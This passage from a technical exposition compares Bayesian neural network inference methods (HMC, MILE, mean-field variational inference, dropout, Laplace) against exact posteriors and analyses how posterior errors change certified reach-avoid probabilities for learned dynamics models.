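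$$r \leftarrow r - \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla U(w), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \epsilon\,r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla U(w).$$
3. Accept the end point with probability $\min\{1, \exp(E_{\text{before}} - E_{\text{after}})\}$. If it fails the test, add the old position to the list again.

Simpler samplers propose small random steps, so they explore the posterior slowly. HMC uses the gradient and can propose a distant point that still has a good chance of acceptance. If the simulated motion were exact, it would conserve energy and the sampler would accept every proposal, but the leapfrog steps conserve energy only approximately. The accept-or-reject test in step 3 corrects for that error, so the samples converge to the exact posterior as their number grows.

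On the two-weight posterior, HMC gives the right answer up to sampling error. A thousand independent samples would give a variance of $3.8\,s^2$ at $(1,1)$, with a standard error of about $0.17\,s^2$. The example also shows why HMC takes so much computation. The posterior has a standard deviation of $0.32\,s$ in its narrowest direction and $1.38\,s$ in its widest. The simulation becomes unstable if the step size $\epsilon$ exceeds twice the smaller standard deviation, or about $0.63\,s$, but the particle has to travel across the widest direction before the new sample is nearly independent of the old one. Five or six leapfrog steps are enough here, but in a network the widths can differ by orders of magnitude, and a trajectory then needs many more steps.

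Every leapfrog step requires the gradient over the whole data set. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, used HMC as the reference for a network with one hidden layer of 50 units and about 80 training points. They ran 50,000 iterations of 100 leapfrog steps, or 5 million gradients. That is feasible for a network as small as the point-mass model, but not for a large network with millions of examples. A finite run may also fail to explore the whole posterior, even when the samples look fine.

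### Samplers that scale further than classical HMC

*Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) divides a sampler's error into three parts: initialisation error from chains that haven't yet reached the bulk of the posterior, discretisation error from the finite step size, and Monte Carlo error from the finite number of samples. The accept-or-reject test removes the discretisation error. But the energy error grows with the number of weights, so larger networks need smaller steps, which slows the sampler.

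MILE, the method of Sommer and colleagues, omits the accept-reject test, so a chain no longer converges to exactly the posterior. The remaining bias should be small if the step size is, and the engineer chooses a step size at which the energy fluctuates very little. The underlying sampler moves a particle through the space of weights at constant speed. The gradient changes only the particle's direction, and added noise keeps it reaching new regions. To reduce the initialisation error, MILE first trains several networks by ordinary optimisation and starts one chain from each. Each chain takes 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps, with two gradients per step, for a total of 120,000 gradients. Sommer and colleagues report that MILE is up to ten times faster than a comparable approach based on the No-U-Turn Sampler, a popular version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) that chooses the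 trajectory length automatically.

MILE computes every gradient on the full data set. Older samplers such as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) and stochastic gradient HMC (SGHMC) use small batches, which adds bias. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) combine the two ideas, using the batch noise as the randomness the sampler already needs. They prove that this causes errors when the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, as it normally is in a network. They correct for this by rescaling each weight by a running estimate of its gradient noise.

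They tested the samplers on known distributions, adding artificial gradient noise and measuring the squared error in the second moments relative to the natural variance. On a ten-dimensional Gaussian with correlated noise, the error was 0.502 for the naive version, 0.189 for SGLD, 0.235 for SGHMC and 0.055 for the rescaled version. The full-data sampler, without the added noise, had an error of 0.0001. Rescaling helps greatly, but a small-batch sampler can still get variances noticeably wrong, even on a Gaussian. Using a sampler therefore doesn't guarantee that $q$ is close to $p$.

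### What each method returns and what it costs

The form of an inference method's output affects both the predictions and the verifier. For example, the exact formula for the posterior mass of a box requires independent Gaussians. If the method returns a list of samples, the verifier can only count how many fall inside the box. The variances in the table are those due to the weights in the two-weight example.

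| Method | Output | Variance at (1,1) | Variance at (1,−1) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | Gaussian with correlation 0.9 | $3.8\,s^2$ | $0.2\,s^2$ | Out of reach for networks |
| Mean-field variational inference (Bayes by Backprop, VOGN, IVON) | A mean and a variance for each weight | $0.38\,s^2$ | $0.38\,s^2$ | Twice the parameters; time per pass from about that of Adam (IVON) to 1.7 times as much (VOGN) |
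| Monte Carlo dropout, keep probability 0.9 | One set of weights with random masks | $0.09(m_1^2+m_2^2)$ | $0.09(m_1^2+m_2^2)$ | Ordinary training, then $T$ network runs per prediction |
| Laplace, full | A mean and a full covariance matrix | $3.8\,s^2$ | $0.2\,s^2$ | Ordinary training, then inverting a matrix with one row per weight |
| Laplace, Kronecker | A mean and two small matrices per layer | $3.8\,s^2$ | $0.2\,s^2$ | Ordinary training, then inverting the small matrices |
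| Laplace, diagonal | A mean and a variance for each weight | $0.38\,s^2$ | $0.38\,s^2$ | Ordinary training and little more |
| Laplace, only $w_2$ uncertain | Fixed $w_1$, Gaussian for $w_2$ | $0.19\,s^2$ | $0.19\,s^2$ | Ordinary training, then inverting a matrix for the uncertain weights only |
| SWAG, idealised | A mean, a diagonal and $K$ saved deviations | About $\alpha/B$ | About $\alpha/B$ | Extra passes through the data and storage for about $K+2$ weight vectors |
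| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | A list of weight vectors | $3.8\,s^2$, with sampling error | $0.2\,s^2$, with sampling error | A full-data gradient per leapfrog step; 5 million in the run by Yao and colleagues |
| MILE | A list of weight vectors from several chains | $3.8\,s^2$, with sampling error and a small bias | $0.2\,s^2$, with sampling error and a small bias | About 120,000 full-data gradients per chain |

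## Where are the approximate posteriors too narrow, and where too wide?

In the two-weight example, the best mean-field posterior had a tenth of the correct variance at the unfamiliar input and almost twice the correct variance at the familiar one. Experiments on real networks show much the same pattern, with too little uncertainty where data are sparse and often somewhat too much where they are plentiful. "Overconfident" here means less uncertain than the exact posterior, so an overconfident posterior can still predict the plant correctly.

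### Uncertainty between two explored regions

Suppose an engineer records a vehicle at low and high speeds but never in between. Many curves fit both groups of data but disagree in the middle, so a good model should be less certain at medium speeds. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves that mean-field Gaussians and Monte Carlo dropout can hardly express this increase in uncertainty in a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\psi(a)=\max(0,a)$.

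For a mean-field Gaussian, take two inputs $\mathbf p$ and $\mathbf q$ and a third input $\mathbf r$ on the straight line between them. The theorem gives the bound

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(\mathbf r)] \le \mathrm{Var}[f(\mathbf p)] + \mathrm{Var}[f(\mathbf q)]$$

in two cases. Either the line passes through the origin and $\mathbf r$ is closer to the origin than $\mathbf p$ and $\mathbf q$ are, or the line crosses a plane $x_d=0$ at a right angle and $\mathbf r$ is closer to that plane than both end points.

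The vehicle fits the case with the plane if the engineer rescales speed so that the low-speed data lie at $-1$ and the high-speed data at $+1$, and compares states that differ only in speed. If the model's standard deviation for the next speed is 0.01 at both $-1$ and $+1$, it can't exceed 0.014 anywhere between them. The limit is 0.01 for dropout with masks on the hidden units only, because the variance is then a convex function of the input.

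The proof for dropout is short. Write the network as $f(\mathbf x)=\sum_i w_i\,\psi(a_i(\mathbf x)) + b$, where $a_i(\mathbf x)$ is the input to hidden unit $i$. With the first layer fixed and independent output weights,

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(\mathbf x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(w_i)\,\psi(a_i(\mathbf x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}(b).$$

Along any line, $\psi(a_i)^2$ is zero on one side of a point and a parabola on the other. This function is convex, and so is a sum of such functions with positive coefficients. Correlated output weights would add terms that can be negative, so the terms could cancel at the data and leave the variance large in the gap. Mean-field Gaussians also have random first-layer weights, which add another term, but Foong and colleagues show that this term still satisfies the weaker bound.

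The theorem concerns the family of distributions, so improving the optimiser or prior doesn't remove its bound. Foong and colleagues list natural-gradient variational inference and the diagonal Laplace approximation among the methods that use the mean-field family. The bound also applies to IVON.

Exact inference in a linear model also gives a convex variance, so convexity alone doesn't show that an approximation is wrong. Foong and colleagues therefore checked what the exact posterior of a network looks like. They used two clusters of data in a plane and a network with 50 hidden units. Their references were HMC and exact inference in an infinitely wide network, which is tractable because such a network is a Gaussian process. The two references almost coincided, and both gave much more uncertainty between the clusters than at them. Mean-field inference and dropout gave no more uncertainty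 in the gap than at the data. In the paper's plots, which extend beyond the clusters, the standard deviation scale runs to about 8.6 for HMC, 1.2 for dropout and 0.4 for mean-field inference.

The theorem does not cover the point-mass model described earlier, because that model's hidden units are sigmoids. A mean-field sigmoid network can represent uncertainty in a gap. For example, a steep unit might have input $20x+b$, where the bias $b$ has mean zero and standard deviation 4, and an output weight of 1. The standard deviation of its output is below 0.01 at $x=\pm1$, where the unit is saturated and the bias barely matters, but about 0.4 at $x=0$. Sigmoid units help dropout less. With the first layer fixed, a sigmoid unit's squared output between two points can't exceed the larger of its squared outputs at those points, so the variance in the gap is still at most the sum of the variances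 at the ends.

Even when the bound applies, it doesn't necessarily cause errors on the plant. The point mass obeys a linear law, so confident interpolation between two explored regions would be right, but it would be badly wrong for a vehicle whose tyres start to slip at medium speed. An engineer whose data have a gap between the regions can't tell which case applies, which is why the exact posterior is wide in the gap.

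### What changes in deeper networks

In principle, networks with two hidden layers don't have this limitation. Foong and colleagues prove that mean-field networks of this depth can simultaneously approximate any continuous mean function and any continuous non-negative variance function arbitrarily closely on a bounded, closed region. The same is true of dropout networks if dropout doesn't mask the inputs.

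The mean-field construction uses two units in the second hidden layer. The earlier weights have almost no variance, so each unit computes an essentially fixed function of the input. One unit computes the desired mean, shifted so that it is never negative, and has an output weight of almost exactly 1. The other computes the square root of the desired variance, and its output weight has mean 0 and variance 1. The network's output therefore has the desired mean and variance at every input, but the theorem does not cover how errors at different inputs are correlated.

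Training does not find such solutions. Foong and colleagues divided the reference standard deviation by that of the approximation at 300 points on the line joining the two clusters, for networks with one to ten hidden layers. Between the clusters the ratio was often around 10, so the approximations were overconfident. At the clusters it was below 1, so they were somewhat too uncertain. More depth didn't help, and random clusters in five dimensions gave similar results. HMC was hard to run reliably beyond two hidden layers, so the reference was the infinitely wide network. The ratios for deep networks therefore also contain some error from the difference in width.

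Foong and colleagues then started the optimiser at a distribution that already had the right uncertainty in the gap. Continuing to maximise the ELBO removed that uncertainty, so they conclude that the objective is at least partly responsible for the loss.

The construction suggests why. A weight with a standard deviation of 1% of its prior value adds at least 4.1 nats to the KL divergence. With two inputs and 50 units in the first hidden layer, the construction has 252 such weights below the output layer, which add about 1,000 nats in total. Uncertainty in the gap doesn't improve the likelihood term to offset this, because there are no data there. This is only one way to produce the right variance, so the figure illustrates how the KL term can penalize it but doesn't prove that every good solution has such a large penalty.

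The errors also affect which data a learner collects. Foong and colleagues tested this on a naval propulsion data set with 14 inputs and 11,934 points. They started each model with five random points, then 50 times added the point where its uncertainty was highest. Predicting zero everywhere gives a test error near 1. With one hidden layer, the Gaussian process ended with an error of 0.04, against 0.12 when the added points were random. Mean-field inference did far worse with the uncertainty-based choices (0.94) than with random points (0.15), and so did dropout (0.69 against 0.22).

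Mean-field inference ignored all the clusters nearest the centre of the data, and dropout stayed uncertain about clusters it had already sampled heavily. These errors did less harm in deeper networks, but only dropout with three hidden layers clearly beat choosing points at random, by about 10%. A learner that explores a plant by sampling where its model is uncertain could make the same mistakes.

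### Ten methods against Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Yao and colleagues compared eight approximate inference methods and two non-Bayesian ones, dropout and ensembles, against the long HMC runs described earlier. An ensemble is a set of networks trained from different starting points. The regression problems had one input, so the HMC runs needed little enough computation to be practical, and a plot could show every error.

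The cubic task used $y=0.1x^3$ plus noise of standard deviation 0.5, with 80 training points in $[-4,-1]$ and $[1,4]$. The test inputs covered the whole range, including the gap. The wave task used $y=-(1+x)\sin(1.2x)$ plus noise of standard deviation 0.2, with only two training points in the middle third of the range. Every method used a standard Gaussian prior and the true noise level. Yao and colleagues ran each method from 20 random starts and kept the run with the highest log-likelihood on validation data.

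The table gives the average width of the 95% predictive intervals and the average log-likelihood of the test targets. For the wave task, it also gives the share of targets inside the intervals and the root-mean-square error (RMSE). Probabilistic backpropagation and black-box alpha replace the usual KL objective with other measures of fit. The matrix Gaussian, normalising-flow and hypernetwork methods use families that can represent correlations between weights.

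| Method | Cubic: width | Cubic: log-likelihood | Wave: width | Wave: coverage | Wave: log-likelihood | Wave: RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC (reference) | 3.09 | −0.42 | 1.79 | 0.86 | −1.40 | 0.85 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 3.24 | −0.45 | 1.67 | 0.46 | −41.12 | 2.33 |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | 2.01 | −0.25 | 0.81 | 0.32 | −106.78 | 2.92 |
| Black-box alpha | 3.21 | −0.48 | 6.57 | 0.78 | −5.41 | 1.86 |
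| Matrix Gaussian | 2.45 | −0.34 | 1.47 | 0.64 | −26.69 | 1.70 |
| Normalising flows | 2.04 | −0.30 | 0.92 | 0.63 | −13.85 | 1.11 |
| Hypernetwork | 2.31 | −0.34 | 1.21 | 0.65 | −12.55 | 1.32 |
| Dropout | 2.12 | −0.33 | 1.64 | 0.60 | −5.99 | 1.45 |
| Ensemble | 2.12 | −0.27 | 1.50 | 0.84 | −6.65 | 0.90 |
| SGLD | 2.06 | −0.28 | 1.37 | 0.75 | −3.60 | 0.86 |
| SGHMC | 3.71 | −0.53 | 2.62 | 0.86 | −1.27 | 1.18 |

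Noise alone would give a width of 1.96 on the cubic task, so probabilistic backpropagation added almost no width of its own. If the width were the same at every input, the epistemic standard deviation would be about 0.61 for HMC, 0.21 for dropout and 0.11 for probabilistic backpropagation. By this rough conversion, the standard deviations for dropout and probabilistic backpropagation are too small by a factor of three to five compared with HMC.

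SGHMC erred in the other direction on both tasks, and black-box alpha did so on the wave task, where it also fitted the data badly and varied a lot between runs. Bayes by Backprop, the mean-field method, had about the right average width on both tasks, but on the wave task its intervals contained only 46% of the targets, against 86% for HMC. Its mean predictions were poor, and its uncertainty was too low in the sparse middle region. The average width can still look right because intervals that are too narrow at some inputs offset intervals that are too wide at others.

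### Why a good score can hide a bad posterior

On the cubic task, the log-likelihood ranked probabilistic backpropagation first and HMC eighth out of eleven. For a Gaussian prediction with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the score of a target $y$ is

$$\log \mathcal N(y\mid m,v) = -\tfrac12\log(2\pi v) - \frac{(y-m)^2}{2v}.$$

The score is best when $v$ equals the squared error $(y-m)^2$, so it rewards uncertainty that matches the test errors, regardless of the exact posterior. The cubic is smooth and the networks interpolated it well, so the errors in the gap were small. HMC was less certain there because the prior allowed many other curves, and this lowered its score.

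The reported errors imply that the test targets contained no noise, since the RMSE for probabilistic backpropagation was 0.12, far below the noise standard deviation of 0.5. On such targets, a perfect mean with only the noise variance of 0.25 would give a log-likelihood of $-0.23$, and any epistemic uncertainty would lower it. RMSE can't show whether a posterior is too narrow or too wide either, because it uses only the predictive mean. Coverage was 100% for every method.

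Narrow intervals scored very badly on the wave task because the function turned in the middle, where the networks predicted it wrongly. Even there, the ranking of methods was unreliable. SGHMC scored slightly better than HMC with intervals 46% wider, and black-box alpha scored better than the ensemble despite fitting the curve much worse.

Tuning makes this worse. Yao and colleagues tried dropout rates of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.05, and selected 0.005 for the cubic task and 0.01 for the wave task. On the cubic task, the validation inputs came from the same two intervals as the training inputs, so validation did not test predictions in the gap between them. An engineer who chooses a dynamics model's inference method by its score on recorded trajectories could therefore select the one that is most overconfident away from them.

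Modeling correlations between weights didn't solve the problem in these experiments. The three methods with richer families had no consistent advantage, and starting several of the variational methods from the average of the HMC samples changed little. Yao and colleagues suggest that the exact posterior lacked the dependencies that the richer families are designed to capture. Their networks were tiny and the tasks artificial, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to a robot, but inference should be easiest on such small problems.

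### Underfitting, and whether depth can replace correlations

The wave task shows a different failure of mean-field inference. Its RMSE of 2.33, compared with 0.85 for HMC, means that the average prediction was wrong too. The ELBO contains the expected squared error, which splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E_q\big[(y-f(x))^2\big] = \big(y-\mathbb E_q[f(x)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_q[f(x)].$$

The objective therefore penalises random weights at every data point. In the exact posterior, errors in one weight can offset errors in another, so individual weights can be uncertain without making the prediction noisy. Errors in independent weights can't offset each other in this way, and each active hidden unit adds its own variance to the prediction. The optimiser can reduce this variance by giving the weights small variances, which increases the KL divergence, or by switching units off.

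Switching a unit off means setting its output weight close to zero with little variance. The incoming weights then have almost no effect on the prediction and can return to the prior, where their KL penalty is zero. If this happens to many units, the remaining ones may be too few to fit the function. Such a posterior can have large variances for most individual weights and still be tightly concentrated around a function that is too simple. If the engineer also estimates the noise from the residuals, the misfit inflates the noise estimate, even where the plant is quite predictable.

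Farquhar and colleagues argued in 2020 that the independence assumption matters less as networks get deeper. The two-weight example shows how this could work. Replace each weight by a product, $w_1=a\,b_1$ and $w_2=a\,b_2$, as in a linear network with one hidden unit. Let $a$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ be independent with mean 1, and give $a$ a variance of 0.09 and the other two a variance of 0.01. Then $w_1$ and $w_2$ share the factor $a$, and

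$$\mathrm{Corr}(w_1,w_2) = \frac{0.09}{0.09+0.01+0.09\times0.01} \approx 0.89.$$

This almost reproduces the correlation of 0.9, which a single mean-field layer could not represent. The predictive variances at $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are also correct, at 3.8 and 0.2 times the variance of one weight.

So a deep mean-field family can contain good approximations, as the theorem for two hidden layers also implies. The disagreement is about whether training finds them. According to Foong and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues judged the approximations by accuracy on classification benchmarks such as ImageNet and by comparing Gaussians fitted to HMC samples of the weights. Foong and colleagues compared the uncertainty of the predictions on regression problems with few inputs. Their evidence is more relevant to a learned dynamics model with six inputs, and depth did not help in their experiments.

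### Does dropout uncertainty shrink as data accumulate?

Dropout's critics object that its uncertainty doesn't respond properly to the amount of data. Beyond the lemma about duplicated data, *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* works through a very simple case in which a network estimates the mean of a random variable as the sum of $d$ equal weights, each kept with probability $\kappa$. The prediction's standard deviation is then always the same fraction of its mean:

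$$\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa\,d}}.$$

With 50 units and a keep probability of 0.9, dropout's standard deviation is 4.7% of the size of the quantity being estimated. This percentage doesn't depend on the number of observations or the weight decay. For noise of standard deviation 1 and a weak prior, the exact posterior for the mean has standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ observations. If the quantity is 10, dropout is too narrow for up to four observations and too wide from the fifth onwards. If the quantity is 0.1, it stays too narrow until about 45,000 observations. The direction of the error therefore depends on the size of the quantity, which for a dynamics model can depend on the choice of units and origin.

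The paper also shows a regression with two hidden layers of 20 units, where the dropout distribution did not settle as data increased, but the distribution from networks trained on resampled data did. *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (2016) warns that the dropout probability effectively determines the uncertainty in advance. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* explains this by treating the masks as unknowns with their own prior. Dropout learns a single value for the weights but keeps drawing the masks from their prior, so the data never update the distribution of the masks.

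Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, separately question whether dropout minimises a KL divergence. Its approximate posterior puts all its mass on finitely many weight vectors, to which a Gaussian prior, and hence the exact posterior, gives probability zero, so the divergence is undefined.

"Variational Bayesian Dropout: Pitfalls and Fixes" shows that two proposed repairs to dropout's variational objective, adding a little noise to the weights and rounding them to a fine grid, lead to the same well-defined objective in the limit. But that objective isn't a lower bound on the evidence, so it is unreliable for tuning the prior, which may explain why users have to tune the prior by validation error. The paper also proves that for a related method, Gaussian dropout with a log-uniform prior, the exact posterior generally doesn't exist as a probability distribution,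 so the method has no true posterior to approximate.

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) had already accepted in *Concrete Dropout* that a constant dropout rate is a defect, and they proposed learning the rate instead. One term in their loss pushes the rate towards 0.5. This term is divided by the number of data points, so with more data it matters less and the fit to the data pushes the rate down. During training, they replace the discrete dropout masks with numbers between 0 and 1 so that the optimiser can differentiate the loss with respect to the rate.

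They tested this on noisy points from a straight line. As the data set grew from 10 to 10,000 points, the epistemic uncertainty fell and the learned dropout rates dropped from about 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. This answers the simple form of the objection, because duplicating the data now changes the distribution. The test doesn't show that the uncertainty falls at the right speed, and *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that the method has no guarantee on its error relative to exact inference. Learning the rate also doesn't help in the gap between two explored regions, because the convexity theorem holds for every dropout rate.

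On standard regression data sets, Gal and colleagues found that the learned dropout rate for the inputs always fell to essentially zero. A short calculation suggests why. If dropout hides an input with probability 0.1, then in a tenth of the draws the network makes the same prediction for any two states that differ only in that input. If the average predictions for those states differ by $\Delta$, at least one of the predictions must have a standard deviation of $0.16\,\Delta$ or more, whatever the network's depth and the amount of data. If two states of the point mass differ only by 1 in one velocity coordinate, their next velocities differ by 0.93, so this minimum standard deviation is about 0.15, nearly twice the 0.08 width of the verifier's cells in velocity.

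*Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks* (2018) raises the opposite concern, that in large networks trained to convergence all dropout samples become nearly the same, and reports that dropout exploration did worse than an ordinary baseline on four Atari games. Both observations can be correct, since a network with enough spare units can learn to give the same output under most dropout masks.

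The dispute has had little effect on practice. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of image classifiers, still uses dropout as a scalable Bayesian approximation. *Quantifying Model Uncertainty of Neural Network-based Turbulence Closures* (2024), which studies a regression problem closer to dynamics, found dropout slightly less accurate than an ensemble of 40 networks and concluded that dropout training creates more variance in the learned functions.

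### How Laplace approximations fail

The bound for gaps applies to a diagonal Laplace approximation when the engineer samples weights and runs the original network. Foong and colleagues point out that MacKay, in early work on Bayesian neural networks, had already noticed that Laplace needs a full covariance matrix for its uncertainty to grow away from the data.

A full covariance matrix brings a different problem if the exact posterior is curved. Take a network that predicts $w_1w_2x$, with a standard Gaussian prior on both weights, and suppose that a huge data set shows the slope to be 1. The exact posterior lies along the curve $w_1w_2=1$. Training ends near $(1,1)$, where the Gauss-Newton matrix assigns almost no variance to the direction $(1,1)$ but leaves the direction $(1,-1)$ at the prior variance of 1. A sample that moves a distance $t$ in that direction has slope

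$$\left(1+\tfrac{t}{\sqrt2}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{t}{\sqrt2}\right) = 1-\tfrac{t^2}{2}.$$

Over the samples, the slope has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71, although given the data, it is almost certainly 1. The approximation is far too wide and its average prediction is wrong by half, and more data would not correct either error.

The error disappears with linearised predictions, because moving along $(1,-1)$ doesn't change the slope to first order. A verifier that runs the original network would still count the bad samples.

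Yao and colleagues saw a similar effect in their cubic task. They fitted one Gaussian, with a full covariance matrix, to the HMC samples and drew predictions from it. The mean and variance of these predictions were very different from HMC's, even though the individual weights had looked close to Gaussian. Some of the discrepancy may come from a poorly estimated covariance, since the fit used about 500 samples for a network with 151 weights.

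Linearised predictions can also be too narrow. Suppose a ReLU in the trained network switches on at $x=1$, and the posterior standard deviation of that switching point is 0.5. At $x=0.5$ the trained unit is off and its derivatives with respect to all its weights are zero, so the linearised model assigns it no variance. But in about 16% of posterior draws the unit is already on at $x=0.5$. The linearised model misses every change in behaviour that begins beyond the trained network's switching points, however uncertain those points are.

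## How does a different posterior change the certified probability?

Suppose an engineer keeps the plant, the data and the policy, but replaces the approximate posterior $q$ with another one, $q'$. Write $L = P - K$ for the verification gap, the amount by which the certificate falls short of the model's exact reach-avoid probability. The certificate then changes by

$$K_{q'} - K_q = (P_{q'} - P_q) - (L_{q'} - L_q).$$

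The certified probability can rise because the new model is more likely to reach the goal, or because the verifier computes a tighter bound. Both often happen when the posterior gets narrower, and you can't tell from the certified probability alone how much each contributed.

### How far the model's own probability can move

At a safe state $x$, the policy picks an action, and $q$ and the exact posterior $p$ each give a predictive distribution for the next state, $T_q(\cdot\mid x)$ and $T_p(\cdot\mid x)$. Let $d(x)$ be the total variation distance between these distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The argument works for any two distributions over weights, not only $q$ and $p$.

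The backward recursion averages the next step's value over the predictive distribution, and that value always lies between 0 and 1. For any function $g$ with values in this range,

$$\left|\int g\,dT_q - \int g\,dT_p\right| \le d(x).$$

The difference is largest when $g$ is 1 wherever $T_q$ has the higher density and 0 elsewhere. The two integrals are then the probabilities of the same event under the two distributions, which differ by at most $d(x)$.

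Now let $V^q_k$ and $V^p_k$ be the value functions under the two posteriors. Adding and subtracting the same term gives

$$V^q_k(x) - V^p_k(x) = \int V^q_{k+1}\,(dT_q - dT_p) + \int \left(V^q_{k+1} - V^p_{k+1}\right) dT_p.$$

The integral on the left of the sum is at most $d(x)$ in size. The other is at most the largest difference between the value functions one step later. Goal states and unsafe states add nothing, because their values are 1 and 0 under any posterior, and at step $N$ the two functions are identical. Each step back from there adds at most the largest $d(x)$, so

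$$|P_q - P_p| \le N \sup_{x\in S} d(x).$$

If the policy changes over time, the supremum also covers the time steps.

With a horizon of 50 steps, the two probabilities differ by at most 0.1 if the distance is 0.002, but a distance of 0.02 gives only the trivial bound of 1. Simulating both models together, so that they move to the same next state as often as possible, gives a slightly tighter bound. They separate with probability at most $d$ per step, where $d$ is the supremum of the distance, so the two probabilities differ by at most $1-(1-d)^N$ over $N$ steps. For $d = 0.02$ and $N = 50$, this bound is 0.64.

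A more informative version keeps the distance at each state instead of replacing it by the supremum:

$$|P_q - P_p| \le \mathbb{E}_p\Big[\sum_{k} d(x_k)\Big],$$

where the sum runs over the steps before the trajectory reaches the goal, leaves the safe set or runs out of time. The same holds for trajectories simulated under $q$. An inference error therefore matters only in states that the policy visits. A posterior can be badly wrong about a corner of the state space without affecting the certificate for a policy that stays away from it.

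### Why a small divergence over weights is too much to ask

Variational inference minimises a KL divergence, so it would be convenient to bound the change in terms of that divergence. Pinsker's inequality seems to allow this. It states that the total variation distance between two distributions is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, with the divergence in nats. The predictive distributions can't be further apart than the posteriors, because the same procedure turns weights into predictions in both cases. Hence

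$$|P_q - P_p| \le N\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}.$$

In the two-weight example, the best mean-field posterior has a divergence of 0.83 nats, which gives a bound of 0.64 for a single step. Divergences add across independent groups of weights, so the bound is 1.12 with three such pairs and 6.4 with 100. Bounds above 1 are uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. To guarantee a difference below 0.1 over 50 steps, the divergence for the whole network would have to be at most 0.000008 nats, about a hundred-thousandth of what one pair contributes.

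A sharper inequality would not help much, because it would still depend on the distance between distributions over weights, which can be large even when the predictions are identical. Reordering the hidden units of a network doesn't change its predictions. If the prior treats the units alike, the exact posterior for a network with 50 hidden units contains $50!$ equivalent copies of every solution. Suppose the copies don't overlap, and $q$ matches one perfectly and puts no mass on the others. The divergence is then $\log 50! \approx 148$ nats and the total variation distance is practically 1, yet $q$ and $p$ give the same predictions and the same reach-avoid probability.

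Comparing the predictive distributions avoids this problem. Noise also makes the predictions more alike than the posteriors are. If the noise variance in the two-weight example equals the posterior variance $s^2$ of one weight, the distance between the exact and the mean-field predictions is about 0.29 at the unfamiliar input $(1,1)$ and 0.03 at the familiar input $(1,-1)$. These distances are more useful than 0.64, but computing them requires the exact posterior.

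### A corridor with a margin of 1

The distance bound covers the worst event, but a control task usually depends on much more specific events. Suppose a vehicle drives along a corridor and succeeds if its sideways deviation stays between $-1$ and 1 for ten steps. The policy corrects the steering after every step, so the model predicts a deviation with the same mean and standard deviation at each step, independently of earlier steps. The probability of success is therefore the one-step probability raised to the tenth power.

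| Predicted mean | One step, standard deviation 0.5 | One step, standard deviation 0.25 | Ten steps, standard deviation 0.5 | Ten steps, standard deviation 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.954 | 0.9999 | 0.63 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.840 | 0.977 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| 1.2 | 0.34 | 0.21 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

With the prediction centred in the corridor, halving the standard deviation raises the probability of success from about 0.63 to 0.999. If noise accounts for a standard deviation of 0.2, the epistemic standard deviation is 0.46 in the wide model and 0.15 in the narrow one, a ratio of about three. The interval widths in Yao and colleagues' cubic task imply roughly the same ratio between Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and dropout. A realistic inference error can therefore decide whether a policy meets a required success probability of 0.9.

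The exact posterior determines whether 0.63 or 0.999 is the more accurate reach-avoid probability. The narrow model overstates this probability by 0.37 if the exact posterior's standard deviation is 0.5, and the wide model understates it by the same amount if the standard deviation is 0.25.

The total variation distance between the two one-step predictions is 0.32, so the bound $N\sup d$ gives 3.2, nearly nine times the actual change. The two distributions differ most in the probability of a deviation of less than 0.34, an event unrelated to the corridor's walls. They differ by only 0.045 per step in the probability of staying inside the corridor, which is the event that matters for the certificate.

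A narrower posterior can raise or lower the certified probability. In the last row of the table, the predicted mean lies outside the corridor, so the vehicle can get back in only if the prediction is wrong. The narrow model assigns less probability to a large enough error, so its one-step probability is 0.21 instead of 0.34. For a single wall at distance $m$ from the predicted mean, the probability of being on the safe side is $\Phi(m/\text{standard deviation})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian distribution function and $m$ is negative if the mean is on the unsafe side. Reducing the standard deviation moves this probability towards 1 if $m$ is positive and towards 0 if it is negative. Good policies mostly keep the predicted mean well inside the safe set, so overconfident posteriors probably raise their certificates, but they can lower those of a bad policy.

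The mean matters as well. In the middle row, moving it by 0.5 lowers the ten-step probability from 0.999 to 0.79 in the narrow model. Mean-field inference can fit the wrong mean function, as it did on the wave task, so replacing the inference method can change a certificate even if the predictive variance stays the same.

The steps are assumed to be independent because the verifier's model redraws the weights at every step, and this exaggerates the effect of the posterior in this example. If the epistemic error stayed the same for the whole run, as it would with one fixed plant, the probability of success in the wide model would be about 0.86 instead of 0.63, since a plant that passes the first step will probably pass the others. In a task where small errors build up without correction, redrawing understates the effect of the posterior, because independent errors partly cancel, unlike a constant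 error.

### How much posterior mass a box of weights holds

How far the certified probability falls below the true probability also depends on the posterior. In the closed-loop algorithm of Wicker and colleagues, each box of weights is centered on a sampled weight vector and has a fixed half-width in every coordinate, which they choose by hand.

For a Gaussian with independent weights, the mass of a box is a product with one factor per weight. Wicker and colleagues gave the formula in their 2020 work on the one-step problem. For a box centred at the posterior mean with a half-width of $h$ standard deviations, it reduces to

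$$\big(2\Phi(h) - 1\big)^{n_w},$$

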